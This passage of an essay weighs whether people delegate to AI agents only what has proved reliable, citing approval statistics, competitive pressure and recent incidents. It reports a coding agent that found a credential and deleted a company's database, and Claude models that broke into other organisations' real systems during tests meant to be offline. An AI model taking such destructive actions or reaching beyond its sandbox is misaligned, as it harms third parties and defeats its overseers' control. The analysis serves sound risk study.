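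Andrej Karpathy estimated in October 2025 that agents would need about a decade of work before they could do the job of an employee. Since then, the newest agents have become able to finish software tasks that take a person about a week, so a 2025 forecast of their capability deserves little weight now. His point about reliability is harder to dismiss, since finishing a long task half the time is far from finishing it 999 times in 1,000. People are already delegating work to agents, so if reliability improved slowly, there would be years of errors. If N × C doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in a decade, and agents would need three more nines of reliability to keep harm from rising.

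### Whether people delegate only what has proved reliable

A more reassuring argument is that stakes are self-limiting. If people hand over work only after an agent has shown that it can do it, N × C can't get far ahead of reliability.

Claude Code's users shift gradually, over hundreds of sessions, toward letting it act without their approval. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action, so they use their judgment when a decision seems worth the time. Anthropic concluded that agents could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It noted that the longest stretches of unsupervised work grew smoothly and didn't jump with each new model, as they might have if people had trusted each improvement immediately.

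Personal experience with an agent is weak evidence about rare errors. By the rule of three, someone who has used an agent for 750 sessions without a serious accident can conclude only that accidents happen in fewer than one session in 250. A team of 50 people who each start ten sessions a week could still have two accidents a week. Trust based on personal experience is reasonable when errors are frequent and small, because users see them and adjust. It gives little protection against an error that deletes a database once in 10,000 sessions.

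Competition also rewards companies that don't wait to delegate. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use automatic approval complete about 25% more code changes. A company that insists on manual approval may therefore produce less than its competitors. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted the automatic check because its engineers were so tired of approval requests that they were starting to turn off permission checks entirely.

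Developers face similar pressure. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, mainly because of its hacking abilities, and urged the companies given access not to use it where reckless actions could do lasting harm. Two months later, Anthropic released the more capable Fable 5 to everyone. It added strong safeguards, but these mostly prevent people from misusing the model and do less to prevent reckless actions by the model itself. In its account of later security incidents, Anthropic called for a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of AI development. Coordination would matter much less if each company could be trusted to wait for proof of reliability.

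The incidents are the strongest evidence against the argument. Anthropic gave its staff early versions of Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review, and later acknowledged that it hadn't known how much risk those versions posed. If a developer with full access to its own model can't judge the risk in advance, its customers are unlikely to do better. The stakes can also rise without anyone choosing to raise them. PocketOS, a software company, hadn't decided to trust a coding agent with its database, but the agent found a credential that allowed it to delete the database, and did so.

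A failure can be extremely rare overall and still be likely in particular circumstances. In the four security incidents, Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests that should have had no internet access. The incidents involved only seven runs, and a search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. But when Anthropic recreated the worst incident in simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

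The organisations affected had not delegated anything to Claude, so they could not respond to an error by delegating less. The argument that stakes limit themselves depends on those harmed having that option. It is strongest for a company like the retailer, which pays for its own wrong refunds and can count them, and weakest where errors are rare, hard to see, or harm someone other than whoever delegated the work.
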